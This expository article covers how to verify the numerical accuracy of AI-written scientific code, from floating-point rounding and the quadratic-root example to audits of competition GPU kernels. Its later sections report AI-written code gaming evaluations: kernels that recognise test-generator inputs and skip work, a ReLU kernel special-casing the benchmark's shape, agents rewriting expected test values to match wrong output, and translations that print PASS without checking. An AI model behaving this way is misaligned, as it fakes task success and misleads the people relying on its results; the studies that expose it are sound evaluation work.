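# Guaranteeing the numerical correctness of AI-written scientific code

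## Where numerical code goes wrong, and what a guarantee is

Weather forecasting, structural engineering and the training of neural networks depend on numerical software, which computes with approximations of real numbers. For decades people trusted such code because experts wrote it and other experts reviewed it. That basis for trust is now weaker, because coding agents (language models that write, run and revise code over many steps) produce numerical routines far faster than anyone can read them. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) audited the five highest-ranked entries in a public competition, at least one of them built with such agents. All five had passed every official test but failed on new inputs.

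A wrong number is easy to miss because it looks like any other number and the program that printed it ends normally. A guarantee of numerical correctness is an argument, which other people or programs can check, that the computed result lies within a stated distance of the exact one. Such an argument has to account for how computers store numbers.

### Floating-point numbers

A computer cannot hold the infinitely many digits of a typical real number, so it keeps a fixed number of leading digits and an exponent, as scientific notation does. A floating-point number has the form M × 2ᵉ, where M is a whole number of at most p binary digits and the exponent e lies between fixed limits. The IEEE 754 standard fixes p and the exponent range for each format. In double precision, the usual format for scientific work, p is 53, or roughly sixteen decimal digits. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod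 and colleagues, 2023) describes as chaos the situation before the standard was adopted in 1985, when every manufacturer had its own arithmetic.

Even a simple decimal such as 0.1 has no exact binary form, as Goldberg points out in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (1991). The gaps between neighbouring doubles also grow as the numbers get larger, from 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ just above 1 to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ near a hundred million.

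The sum or product of two floating-point numbers usually falls into one of these gaps. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root, IEEE 754 requires the machine to round as if it had first computed the exact result, by default to the nearest floating-point number. The relative error of one such rounding is at most the unit roundoff, u = 2⁻ᵖ, if the result is within the format's normal range. Half precision and bfloat16, both in the table below, are 16-bit formats common in machine learning.

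| Format | p | Unit roundoff u | Smallest normal number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Half precision | 11 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,504 |
| Single precision | 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Double precision | 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Rounding-error analysis condenses all this into one line, the standard model. For each basic operation ∘,

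computed(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u.

As long as each d is small, a proof can follow all the d's through a program and bound their combined effect without using their exact values. *Mechanizing Olver's Error Arithmetic* (2025) states that the formula holds only if there is no overflow, no underflow, and no exceptional values.

Those exceptional, or special, values are part of the standard. When a result is too large for the format, the machine returns an infinity. For 0/0, or the square root of a negative number, it returns NaN ("not a number"), and nearly all further arithmetic on a NaN gives NaN again. There are also two zeros, +0 and −0, which compare as equal although 1/(+0) and 1/(−0) are opposite infinities. Goldberg defends the design because it lets a calculation continue past an exceptional operation instead of halting, which is useful when, say, a root-finder evaluates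 a function outside its domain. The drawback is that the program also keeps running when something has gone wrong.

Analysts mostly ignore special values because, as *A Theory of Complexity, Condition and Roundoff* (2014) explains, overflow and underflow are rare, while rounding errors are everywhere. That assumption was reasonable in double precision, but Boldo and colleagues warn that overflow and total loss of accuracy can occur very quickly in the small number formats used in machine learning.

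Rounding also breaks some rules of algebra. In double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) + 1 gives 10¹⁶ because each 1 is rounded away, while 10¹⁶ + (1 + 1) gives 10¹⁶ + 2. Two formulas that are equal on paper can therefore give different results in code, and sometimes only one of them is accurate enough to use.

### The smaller root of a quadratic

Take the equation x² + bx + 1 = 0 with b greater than 2. Both roots are real and negative, and the one closer to zero is

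x = (−b + √(b² − 4))/2.

For b = 10⁸ the exact root is −1.00 × 10⁻⁸. In double precision the formula returns about −7.45 × 10⁻⁹, an error of 25%.

Double precision holds both b² = 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁶ − 4 exactly. The square root of 10¹⁶ − 4 is 10⁸ − 2.0 × 10⁻⁸, but doubles in this region lie 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the program rounds it to the nearest one, 10⁸ − 1.49 × 10⁻⁸. This is the only rounding in the calculation, and its relative error is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, less than half of u. Subtracting b then leaves −1.49 × 10⁻⁸ instead of −2.0 × 10⁻⁸, and halving that gives −7.45 × 10⁻⁹.

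Numerical analysts call this cancellation. The subtraction removes the leading digits that the two operands share, so an error in their last digits moves into the leading digits of the result. The subtraction itself adds no error, because the difference of two sufficiently close floating-point numbers is exact by Sterbenz's lemma, one of the tools in *Lord of the Precision, the Two Floats* (2026). Goldberg therefore calls cancellation catastrophic when the operands already carry rounding errors and benign when they are exact.

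The cure is to do the cancelling on paper. Multiply top and bottom by b + √(b² − 4). The numerator becomes (b² − 4) − b² = −4, and after dividing out a 2,

x = −2/(b + √(b² − 4)).

Now the program adds two positive numbers, so a small relative error in one of them stays small in the sum. At b = 10⁸ the result is −1.00 × 10⁻⁸, with a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶.

The standard model extends this result from one example to a whole range of b. For large b, the square root halves the rounding errors from b² and b² − 4 to at most u/2 each, then adds up to u of its own, for a total of 2u. In the sum b + √(b² − 4), this error shrinks to u, because b has no error and makes up about half the sum. The addition and the division add up to u each, so the total is about 3u, whether b is 10 or 10¹⁵⁰. The same analysis of the textbook form gives a worst-case error of about b²u, which is a harmless 10⁻¹²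 at b = 100 and more than 100% at b = 10⁸.

Neither form is safe for every b. When b = 10²⁰⁰, b² overflows to infinity, so the textbook form returns infinity and the rewritten form returns −0, although the true root, −10⁻²⁰⁰, is an ordinary double. When b = 1, there is no real root and both forms return NaN.

Forsythe (1966), in *How Do You Solve a Quadratic Equation?*, demonstrated the same problem in eight-digit decimal arithmetic with x² − 10⁵x + 1 = 0. The textbook formula returned 0 for a root near 10⁻⁵. The absolute error was small, but Forsythe objected that no digit was correct and argued that users of quadratics need a small relative error however small the root. The example has been in textbooks ever since. Even so, Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar (2026), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software*, found that language models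 improved 67.2% of 2,037 inaccurate expressions, compared with 93.7% for Herbie, a conventional rewriting tool.

### When the problem itself is sensitive

Some problems magnify errors whatever formula the code uses. The condition number is the factor by which a problem can magnify a small relative change in the input into a relative change in the exact answer. For the smaller root, it is b/√(b² − 4).

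At b = 10⁸ this is 1. Change b by one part in a million and the root changes by one part in a million. The data determine the root very well, so the 25% error is entirely the formula's doing. At b = 2.0001, where the two roots nearly merge, the condition number is 100, and an uncertainty in the sixteenth digit of b becomes an uncertainty in the fourteenth digit of the root. If b comes from a measurement or an earlier rounded calculation, no rewriting gets those digits back. (If b is exact one can do better, for instance by computing b² − 4 as (b − 2)(b + 2), where the cancellation is benign.)

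Forsythe gives a good example of a sensitive case. In eight-digit arithmetic, the textbook formula finds that x² − 4x + 3.9999999 = 0 has a double root at 2.0000000. The true roots are about 2.000316 and 1.999684, so the answer is wrong from the fourth decimal on. But 2.0000000 is the exact double root of a neighbouring equation whose coefficients differ from the given ones by at most 0.8 of a unit in the last place. The forward error is the distance from the computed answer to the exact one, and the backward error is the distance from the given problem to the one the program solved exactly. As a rule of thumb, the forward error is at most the condition number times the backward error, so analysts often bound an algorithm's backward error separately from the condition number, which depends on the user's data.

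### Four sources of a wrong answer

Von Neumann and Goldstine (1947), in *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order*, listed four sources of error in a computation: the mathematical model idealises reality, the data are inexact, finite procedures replace infinite ones, and the machine rounds. They left errors in the model to the science it came from and, strictly speaking, errors in the data to the observers. Someone who checks code can also set these two aside, but needs to add programming mistakes, which were not the paper's subject. It also helps to split the third source into errors from finite step sizes and errors from iterations that stop too soon, since different tools deal with each.

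The code may compute the wrong formula. If it uses b² + 4 instead of b² − 4, the formula's exact value at b = 10⁸ is +10⁻⁸, when the correct answer is −10⁻⁸. Extra precision does not fix this error, and a test with an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would miss it because the two values differ by only 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Discretisation error comes from replacing derivatives or integrals with finite steps, and it is present even in exact arithmetic. A standard first example is approximating a derivative by (f(x + h) − f(x))/h. If f and its second derivative are about 1 in size, the finite step causes an error of about h/2. Shrinking h reduces that error, but cancellation in the numerator then amplifies the rounding error, which can reach about 2u/h. In double precision the best compromise is an h near 2 × 10⁻⁸, which leaves roughly eight correct digits out of sixteen. A worse problem is instability, which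 small steps alone may not prevent. Von Neumann and Goldstine recall a result of Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy that, for a certain equation of gas flow, the stepwise approximation can be unstable unless the time step is also small enough relative to the space step.

An iteration may stop too early. The quadratic can be rearranged as x = −1/(b + x), so a program can start from x = 0 and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. At b = 10⁸ one step is enough. At b = 2.0001 each step removes only about 2% of the remaining error. A program that stops once two successive values differ by less than 10⁻⁶ is then still about 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the root, fifty times the tolerance its author presumably intended.

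Rounding error remains even when the formula is right, the steps are fine enough and the iteration has converged. All four sources of error affect the same printed number, and it is impossible to tell from that number how much each contributed. A proof that bounds one of them does not bound the other three, so a guarantee usually has to combine several results.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence that numerical code is correct must show that it meets an accuracy requirement. This is a written statement of the largest error allowed, the inputs that limit applies to, and what the code must do with special values.

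A test runs the code on some inputs and compares the results with trusted ones, so it shows only how the code behaves on those inputs. The textbook form will pass every test that uses a b between 3 and 100 and a relative tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, because b²u stays near 10⁻¹² or below. A computer can try every input to a function of one single-precision variable, since there are only about four billion, but exhaustive testing is infeasible in double precision or with several variables.

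An enclosure is an interval guaranteed to contain the exact result, for one run or for one box of inputs. Interval arithmetic produces it by rounding the lower end down and the upper end up at every step. For the textbook form at b = 10⁸, the enclosure runs from −1.49 × 10⁻⁸ to −7.45 × 10⁻⁹. It contains the root but is too wide to determine even the first digit.

A bound proved for all inputs in a domain is a theorem about the code, and it covers even inputs that nobody has tried. For the rewritten form, one can prove that the relative error stays below 4u for every double b from 10 to 10¹⁵⁰. The theorem holds only under its assumptions, so the bound does not apply at b = 10²⁰⁰, where b² overflows.

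A certificate is a record that an independent checker can use to confirm a claim without trusting whoever produced it. It may accompany a proof or certify a single computed answer. Checking a single answer requires no information about the program that produced it. For example, substituting the computed root −7.45 × 10⁻⁹ into x² + 10⁸x + 1 gives 0.255 instead of zero. This difference is called the residual. The slope of the polynomial there is about 10⁸, so the answer is off by about 2.55 × 10⁻⁹, and the checker rejects it.

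A checking method is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it never accepts code or a result that breaks the stated requirement. Enclosures, proved bounds and certificates are sound if the tools that implement them are built correctly, but testing on a sample of inputs is not.

A sound checker that always finishes must reject some correct code. If it always gave the right verdict on whether a program's output stays within tolerance, it would also solve the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can. In practice, checkers reject correct code long before they reach this logical limit, because they use bounds that assume every rounding error takes its worst value at once. The worst-case bound for the textbook form at b = 10⁸ is above 100%, while the actual error is 25%. A checker that relied on that bound would reject the code for a (very lax) requirement of 50%, which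 the code meets. In the preface to Darulová (2014), *Programming with Numerical Uncertainties*, the thesis supervisor Viktor Kunčak describes estimates that combine errors operation by operation as "correct, but useless". Kunčak adds that automated provers can take super-exponential time, so users must be prepared for a failure as the answer. A sound tool has to count that failure as a rejection.

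### Origins

The theory grew out of a worry about solving linear equations. The statistician Harold Hotelling had argued that solving n equations by elimination, the method taught in schools, requires n log₁₀ 4 extra digits. For 150 equations that is about 90 extra digits, which would have made the new electronic computers nearly useless for solving them. Von Neumann and Goldstine proved rigorous error bounds for inverting matrices and concluded that inverting matrices of order 15, 50 and 150 usually loses 8, 10 and 12 digits of precision, respectively. The "usually" depends on an assumption about which matrices come up, but the bounds for individual matrices hold without it. *John von Neumann's Analysis of Gaussian Elimination* (2011), a history in *SIAM Review*, calls their paper the first modern one in numerical analysis.

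Turing's *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes* (1948) reached conclusions similar to von Neumann's, which Turing had heard about at Princeton in January 1947, before finishing his own proofs. Turing showed that Hotelling's exponential build-up of error can happen, but only in exceptional cases. The main limit on accuracy is the matrix itself. Turing took a well-behaved pair of equations and replaced the first with the second plus one-hundredth of the first. The new pair has the same solution, but its two equations are nearly identical, so rounding causes much larger errors. Turing introduced the condition number to measure this sensitivity to rounding. The mathematician Froilán M. Dopico says the paper deeply influenced James Wilkinson's definitive 1961 analysis of elimination.

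The same paper separates the question of how accurate a computed result is from the question of whether a method that has not yet been run will give accurate results. Turing dealt with the first question quickly, using the result's residual, and spent most of the paper on the second.

In *Checking a large routine*, a talk given at a Cambridge conference in June 1949, Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition. If the sheet shows only the final total, the checker must redo the whole sum because of the carries. If it also shows the total of each column, several people can check the columns separately. Turing proposed that programmers likewise write down what should be true at chosen points in a program. Wiedijk's *A large routine* points out that Turing's three pages already contain the main ideas of program verification: invariants to show that the result is right, and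 a separate argument that the program ends. Tony Hoare gave these ideas a logic twenty years later. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* redoes the proof in Why3, a modern verification tool, and the invariant of the outer loop fits on one line. Turing's example computes factorials by repeated addition of whole numbers, so the proof never has to deal with rounding.

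## How AI-written numerical code fails after passing its tests

In summer 2026, GPU MODE, a community of programmers who write code for graphics processors (GPUs), held four public competitions for fast linear algebra. Entrants submitted kernels, small routines that each perform one computationally heavy operation. Kernels that passed the organisers' accuracy tests were ranked by speed. Fountoulakis and colleagues audited the leading entries in all four competitions. Their most detailed results come from the second of two competitions on QR factorisation. Its organisers had set sensible error limits and published their checker, so careless testing does not explain what the audit found.

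### The QR competition

A QR factorisation writes a matrix A as a product QR. The columns of Q have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Statistical software uses it to fit models by least squares. In exact arithmetic QᵀA equals R and QᵀQ equals the identity matrix I, so a checker can measure by how much the computed factors miss. For a single-precision matrix of order n (n rows and n columns), the competition required

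‖R − QᵀA‖₁ ≤ 20nε‖A‖₁ and ‖QᵀQ − I‖₁ ≤ 100nε.

Here ‖·‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column, and ε = 2⁻²³ is twice the unit roundoff of single precision. Every returned number also had to be finite.

Code should meet these limits even when the matrix is badly conditioned, because both quantities are residuals. Householder's method, the standard one, clears one column at a time with a reflection. It keeps both residuals small even for rank-deficient matrices, in which some columns are linear combinations of others.

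Each entry went through 22 test cases, then 12 more that the organisers both checked and timed. The winner took 1.22 milliseconds, 107 times faster than the baseline, which calls NVIDIA's QR routine and took 131 milliseconds.

For the audit, Fountoulakis and colleagues kept the organisers' checker, input generator and GPU model, and generated more matrices. They combined seven sizes, ten matrix families, five conditioning settings and three random seeds to get 1,050 test cases. Only 945 of the inputs were distinct, because the generator ignores or overrides the conditioning setting in two families.

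| Entry | Failures on the 12 timed cases | Failures on the 1,050 audit cases | Matrix families with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 0 | 155 (14.8%) | 9 of 10 |
| 2nd place | 0 | 46 (4.4%) | 2 of 10 |
| 3rd place | 0 | 327 (31.1%) | 9 of 10 |
| 4th place | 0 | 3 (0.3%) | 1 of 10 |
| 5th place | 0 | 357 (34.0%) | 10 of 10 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The winning entry returned non-finite values for every rank-deficient matrix of order 32, 176 or 352. The runner-up failed only on matrices with badly scaled rows and on batches that mixed several kinds of conditioning. The fourth-placed entry used its own fast methods on some inputs and a standard QR routine as a fallback on others. Every output the auditors could identify as coming from the fallback passed, and all three failures came from the fast methods.

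A fast method can easily fail in this way. Householder's reflections have to run one after another, which leaves much of a GPU idle. A well-known shortcut computes AᵀA with a single large matrix multiplication and recovers R from it by Cholesky factorisation, which splits a suitable symmetric matrix into a triangular matrix and its transpose. But forming AᵀA squares the condition number. For example, if A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 10⁻⁴), the last entry of AᵀA is 1 + 10⁻⁸, which single precision rounds to 1. All four entries are now 1, so R has a zero on its diagonal, and dividing by that zero produces an infinity and a NaN. Householder's method handles this matrix without difficulty because it is already triangular. In July 2026 one entrant, sankalp, listed a Cholesky-based route for matrices of order 4,096 among the breakthroughs that made the entry fast, in *Auto-research with codex*. The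 winning entry showed the same symptom as the example above, but its failure may have had a different cause.

Four of the five audited entries also contain code that checks whether an input of a size that counts towards the score looks like one of the generator's constructions, and handles it differently if so. When the order is 1,024, one entry inspects four matrices in a batch. If those four fit the generator's recipe for nearly rank-deficient matrices, the kernel factors only 768 of the 1,024 columns of every matrix in the batch, without checking the others. Some numerical analysts now design test suites to make this sort of gaming harder, though they have no proof that this is enough to stop it.

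The checker was also more lenient than its formula suggests. As a control, the auditors rounded each input to bfloat16, which drops 16 of the 24 significant bits, and then called NVIDIA's routine. The checker rejected all 300 results at orders 32 and 176, but only 49 of 450 at orders 1,024 and above. Its tolerances grow with n, as is usual. By order 4,096 the limit on the first residual is about 1% of ‖A‖₁, or two and a half times the unit roundoff of bfloat16, so passing at that size does not show that an entry has single-precision accuracy.

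### The other three competitions

Fountoulakis and colleagues examined twenty entries, five from each of four competitions. All had passed the scored cases of their own round, but eighteen failed on further inputs. These included all five entries from the first QR competition, which failed 193, 73, 73, 245 and 3 of the 1,050 cases even under that round's looser checker.

In the competitions on Cholesky factorization and symmetric eigendecomposition (finding the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix), the auditors counted a failure only if NVIDIA's routine passed on the same input. All five Cholesky entries failed on at least one of 567 inputs, and three of the five eigendecomposition entries failed on at least one of 996. NVIDIA's eigensolver failed the checker on 38 inputs and stopped with a convergence error on two more, so the auditors did not count failures on those 40 inputs.

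The auditors then reran up to five failures per entry three times each. Failures recurred in seven of the eight entries. The eighth, a Cholesky kernel, had failed on 85 inputs but passed all fifteen reruns, and the auditors could not establish why. Such inconsistency complicates any argument from tests, since a kernel that passes on an input once may fail on it later.

They did not rerun the QR failures in this way, and their QR environment was slightly newer than the organisers' (PyTorch 2.12.1 instead of 2.12.0, for example). The difference probably matters little, because in the newer environment the baseline passed everything and the five second-round entries still passed their twelve timed cases.

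The larger limitation is the choice of kernels. The audited kernels were the fastest entries in contests that rewarded only speed once the tests were passed, so they are the most likely to have cut accuracy as far as the tests allowed. Nobody audited the slower entries or a sample of ordinary AI-written code. The failure rates also depend on the audit's mix of matrices, which gives ten families equal weight, and would differ for an application with no rank-deficient matrices.

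It is also unclear exactly how much of the code agents wrote. The organisers had invited "you and your agents". The fifth-placed entrant described nearly 2,000 experiments with coding agents in fifteen days. The entrant sankalp, who came twelfth of 183 and whose entry was not in the audit, made more than 1,500 submissions in fourteen days with OpenAI's agent Codex, sometimes leaving it to work overnight and otherwise steering it every two or three hours. Both entrants were new to QR. One question sankalp kept asking Codex was which numerical tricks might "exploit the precision slack", meaning the gap between a kernel's error and the permitted error. This was reasonable under the rules, but an agent that uses up all the slack on the test inputs leaves no margin for harder ones.

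### Test inputs that hide the fault

Much of the research on AI-written kernels has used easier inputs than the difficult matrices the GPU MODE generator produced. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 problems in which a model must replace operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, with faster kernels. The standard test fills the inputs with random numbers between 0 and 1 and accepts errors of up to about 10⁻³. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested kernels from seven models on the same inputs and on three copies, multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

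For 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed the extended one. The usual figure is 29 problems (11.6%), which excludes six where a separate correction to the speed measurement also changed the result. Negating the inputs caught the most failures.

The most blatant case concerns ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so an input containing only positive numbers stays the same. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned any input with exactly the benchmark's dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216, unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374 times. The kernel computed ReLU correctly on inputs of any other shape, so tests that varied only the shape would not have found the error.

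A second failure looks more like an ordinary bug. One kernel from the same model rescales groups of numbers by their variance, which it computes as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula needs only one pass through memory, but it is prone to the same cancellation as the textbook quadratic formula. For the three numbers 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002, the variance is 2/3. In single precision, with rounding after each operation, the mean of the squares and the square of the mean both come out as 100,020,000, so the formula returns zero. The kernel passed the standard test with an error below 10⁻⁴, but its error reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large and 0.089 on inputs scaled down by a hundred. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first error to cancellation and the second to the near-zero variance. Cancellation alone does not fully explain the first, because tripling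 a set of numbers multiplies both terms by nine and leaves the relative loss the same. But the kernel applies a nonlinear function and adds an offset before it computes the variance, so tripling its inputs does not simply triple the numbers that enter the formula.

The extended tests covered only four fixed distributions, and some shortcuts still passed. Two language models read the source code of the 453 surviving kernels that ran faster than PyTorch, and a manual review of the ones both had flagged confirmed four more shortcuts. The study also included only code that models wrote in one attempt, without running it. Its headline correctness rates, such as 98.4% for GPT-5.5, count a problem as solved if any one of five kernels passes, so they are a poor guide to the chance that a particular kernel is right.

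*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) widens the tests by varying the shape of the input as well as the numbers, and compares each result with a double-precision computation. This method caught all nine faulty kernels in a prepared collection of 24 and accepted the fifteen correct ones. That is good evidence that it can distinguish faulty kernels from correct ones, but because the collection was prepared, the result doesn't show how common the faults are.

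Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, ran twelve checks on 2,638 machine-generated kernels that a public system had already accepted. Each check tests a property that a correct kernel should have. Several use no tolerance, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain failures on those checks. The field's standard test accepted 1,487 kernels that the twelve checks rejected, and rejected 14 that they accepted. The 1,487 figure assumes that a correct kernel must have all twelve properties, but many of these kernels would still fail if a few of the properties were not required.

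### When the model writes its own checks

In all these cases, someone other than the model chose the tests. A scientist who asks an agent for a simulation usually has no such tests, so the agent writes both the code and its tests.

In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) had three language models translate 30 programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three systems for programming parallel hardware. During translation, their software accepted a program if it compiled, ended normally and printed no word that signals failure. Of the 999 programs they examined, from their own system and an older one, about 700 passed. A stricter review afterwards rejected 117 of these, or about one in six.

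Only 28 of the 117 were plain numerical errors. In one of these, an image program, the error in a colour channel reached 255, the full range of an eight-bit channel. Another 31 programs contained placeholders, such as a kernel that only filled its output with zeros. In 25 more, the translation skipped the original program's self-check. One of them still printed PASS without comparing its result with the reference. The model could omit the check because it was part of the program being translated.

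These counts are estimates. The stricter reviewer was a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had also written a third of the translations. It judged each program from its source code and printed output without running it again, so it could easily have missed a small error in a plausible-looking number. The first check, whether a program exited normally, was also very weak. The study therefore shows how little a normal exit proves, but it provides less evidence about which errors would pass a good numerical test.

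Stronger evidence comes from engineering. The finite element method divides an object such as a plate or a beam into small pieces and solves equations for how they move together. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) gave 15 models 17 finite element tasks, each with a detailed specification, and compared the results with a reference implementation on inputs the models had not seen. Each model attempted each task five times. Without running any code, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 87.1% of its attempts, and the weakest in 32.9%.

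An average like this can hide a lot of inconsistency. The study therefore reports two further numbers for three attempts at a task. Pass@3 is the probability that at least one succeeds, and Pass³ is the probability that all three do. If c of the five recorded attempts succeeded, the estimates are

Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3)/C(5, 3) and Pass³ = C(c, 3)/C(5, 3),

where C(m, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from m. Suppose c = 3. There are ten ways to choose three attempts from five. All ten include a success, since only two attempts failed, but just one of the ten consists entirely of successes. Pass@3 is then 100% and Pass³ is 10%.

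Six of the models also worked as agents in two software environments that let them run and revise their code. Claude Opus 5 reached a Pass@3 of 96.5% in the simpler environment, but its Pass³ there was 77.1%. The highest Pass³ for any of the twelve combinations of model and environment was 78.8%. Pass³ is the number that matters for a user who cannot independently recognise the right answer, because one correct program among three is of little use to them.

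The agents could test their code before submitting it, and in the simpler environment they could not submit until they had run some code without an error. Of the 926 programs they submitted, 249 (about 27%) were still wrong. Hamdi and colleagues examined the records of these 249 runs to find out why the agents' own checks had not caught the mistake. A run can appear in several rows of the table.

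| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of input | 73.1% | Testing a 3D solver only on a cube, when it failed on distorted shapes |
| Only general properties | 70.3% | Treating a symmetric stiffness matrix as proof of a correct one |
| Same error in code and test | 28.5% | Misreading a material parameter in both |
| Test changed to fit the output | 12.0% | Replacing a correct expected stress with the code's wrong one |
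| Code edited after the last test | 6.0% | A late change that made accumulated plastic strain negative |
| Test too loose to fail | 4.4% | A tolerance larger than the expected displacement |

The first two weaknesses are familiar from human work, and better test inputs would help with both. More tests won't help with the third unless their expected values come from an independent source. In the quadratic example, a model that writes b² + 4 instead of b² − 4 in the program will use the same wrong formula to calculate the expected values, and the two will agree to sixteen digits at every b it tries.

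The table covers only failed runs. Many correct programs may have had equally narrow tests, so the percentages do not measure how dangerous each weakness is. Three language models labelled each run, and they disagreed about 145 of the 249 runs, which then went to a fourth model.

The models' skill at writing code was rather different from their skill at testing it. Hamdi and colleagues asked the models only for tests, which had to accept a correct program and reject known faulty ones. Of Claude Fable 5.1's tests, 49.9% did both, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's.

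### A separate tester

These results suggested splitting the work between two agents, which a further experiment tested. One agent wrote the code, and the other wrote tests from the specification without seeing the source code or the first agent's conversation. The tester kept its tests from one version to the next, and only it could approve a submission. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass³ was 88.8%, the highest of any arrangement in the study. With the roles reversed, the figures were 91.8% and 84.7%.

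One run illustrates what the tester contributed. The coder's first program for a rubber-like material matched a known exact solution to within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but that solution describes a uniform deformation, which can hide errors. The tester tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its fifteen tests failed. Correcting one part of the solver reduced the failures to four. The tester then shifted the whole boundary by the same distance. The interior point should have moved by that distance too, but it did not. The coder traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 tests and the independent evaluation.

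It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the separation itself. The two models had worked alone only without running code, where Astra's Pass³ was 68.8% and Fable's was 79.4%. The paired arrangement added both execution and a second agent, and nobody ran either model as a single agent with the same budget. Sixteen of the 170 submissions from the two pairings were still wrong, and the tester had approved all sixteen. Programs were judged by whether they agreed with a reference program on a limited set of inputs. This is a better test than the agents' own, but a program that passes it could still be wrong on other inputs.

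### Reading the code for errors

A model can also look for numerical errors by reading the code, which does not require having the right test input. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (Taldir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 90 short C programs, with 1,130 inputs in total. For each input, the model had to name which of six problems, if any, would occur: cancellation, an unsafe test for equality, division by zero, overflow, underflow or a NaN. The models were scored by F1, which is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct labels, FP false alarms and FN misses, so a perfect classifier scores 1.

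The strongest recent models scored above 0.90 overall. Averaged over all 17 models, the score was 0.83 for division by zero, 0.65 for underflow and 0.61 for cancellation. These averages include small models from as early as 2023, and the newest model dates from February 2026, so they are a better guide to which errors are hard than to what current models can do. Underflow and cancellation are harder because they depend on the relative sizes of numbers, which aren't visible in a line of code. The models also tended to miss overflow in the middle of a calculation when the final answer was an ordinary number, as happens with the quadratic formula at b = 10²⁰⁰.

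Reading code can catch numerical errors that running it misses. The reference labels came from FPChecker, a tool that monitors a program's arithmetic as it runs. In an early comparison, answers from the model gpt-oss-120b differed from FPChecker's labels on 86 inputs, and the model's answers were correct on 28 of them. For instance, FPChecker had missed cancellation inside combined multiply-and-add instructions and invalid arguments to library functions such as the logarithm. Taldir and colleagues rewrote the programs so that FPChecker would catch these cases.

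However, even a perfect score would not show whether the output is accurate. The benchmark counts a cancellation as an error even when it doesn't harm the result. On some other inputs, rounding errors build up until the output has lost between 26 and 62 bits. FPChecker detects no exceptional event in these runs, so the benchmark labels them "no error", and a model that warns about them loses points.

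## Stating the accuracy the code must meet

Whether numerical code is correct depends on what its users need. The textbook formula for the smaller root of x² + bx + 1 = 0 fails at b = 10⁸, but someone whose b stays between 3 and 100 can use it safely. Before anyone can prove or test that code is accurate enough, somebody has to write down how accurate it must be.

### What a requirement contains

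For the rewritten formula, −2/(b + √(b² − 4)), a complete requirement might be:

> For every double b from 10 to 10¹⁵⁰, the result differs from the exact root by at most 4u times the size of the root. For every other input, including infinities and NaN, the result is NaN.

This specification sets the input domain, the error measure, the tolerance and the treatment of special values. The formula returns −0 at b = 10²⁰⁰ and an ordinary number at b = 5, so the programmer has to add a range check to meet the specification.

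For code that works on arrays, the domain must also include the array sizes and number formats. Benchmarks for AI-written kernels usually test only one size and one format. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* includes a faulty kernel for softmax, a function that turns a row of numbers into positive weights adding up to 1. The kernel passed all ten tests at regular sizes but failed 13 of 30 when the sizes also included awkward ones such as 3.

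The same result can pass under one error measure and fail under another. At b = 10⁸ the two formulas compare as follows, where a unit in the last place (ulp) is the gap between neighbouring doubles at the size of the exact answer.

| Measure | Textbook formula | Rewritten formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Relative error | 25% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Error in ulps | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.5 |
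| Residual | 0.25 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

An absolute tolerance makes sense when the result will be added to something of known size. For this root, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would accept even zero. Relative error works at any scale but is undefined when the exact answer is zero. One ulp is between u and 2u times the number itself, so an error in ulps is a relative error expressed in the format's resolution. A checker can compute a residual without knowing the exact answer, which is why the QR competition used residuals. However, a small residual implies a small forward error only if the problem is well conditioned.

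Test suites usually combine absolute and relative error and accept a result if

|result − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|.

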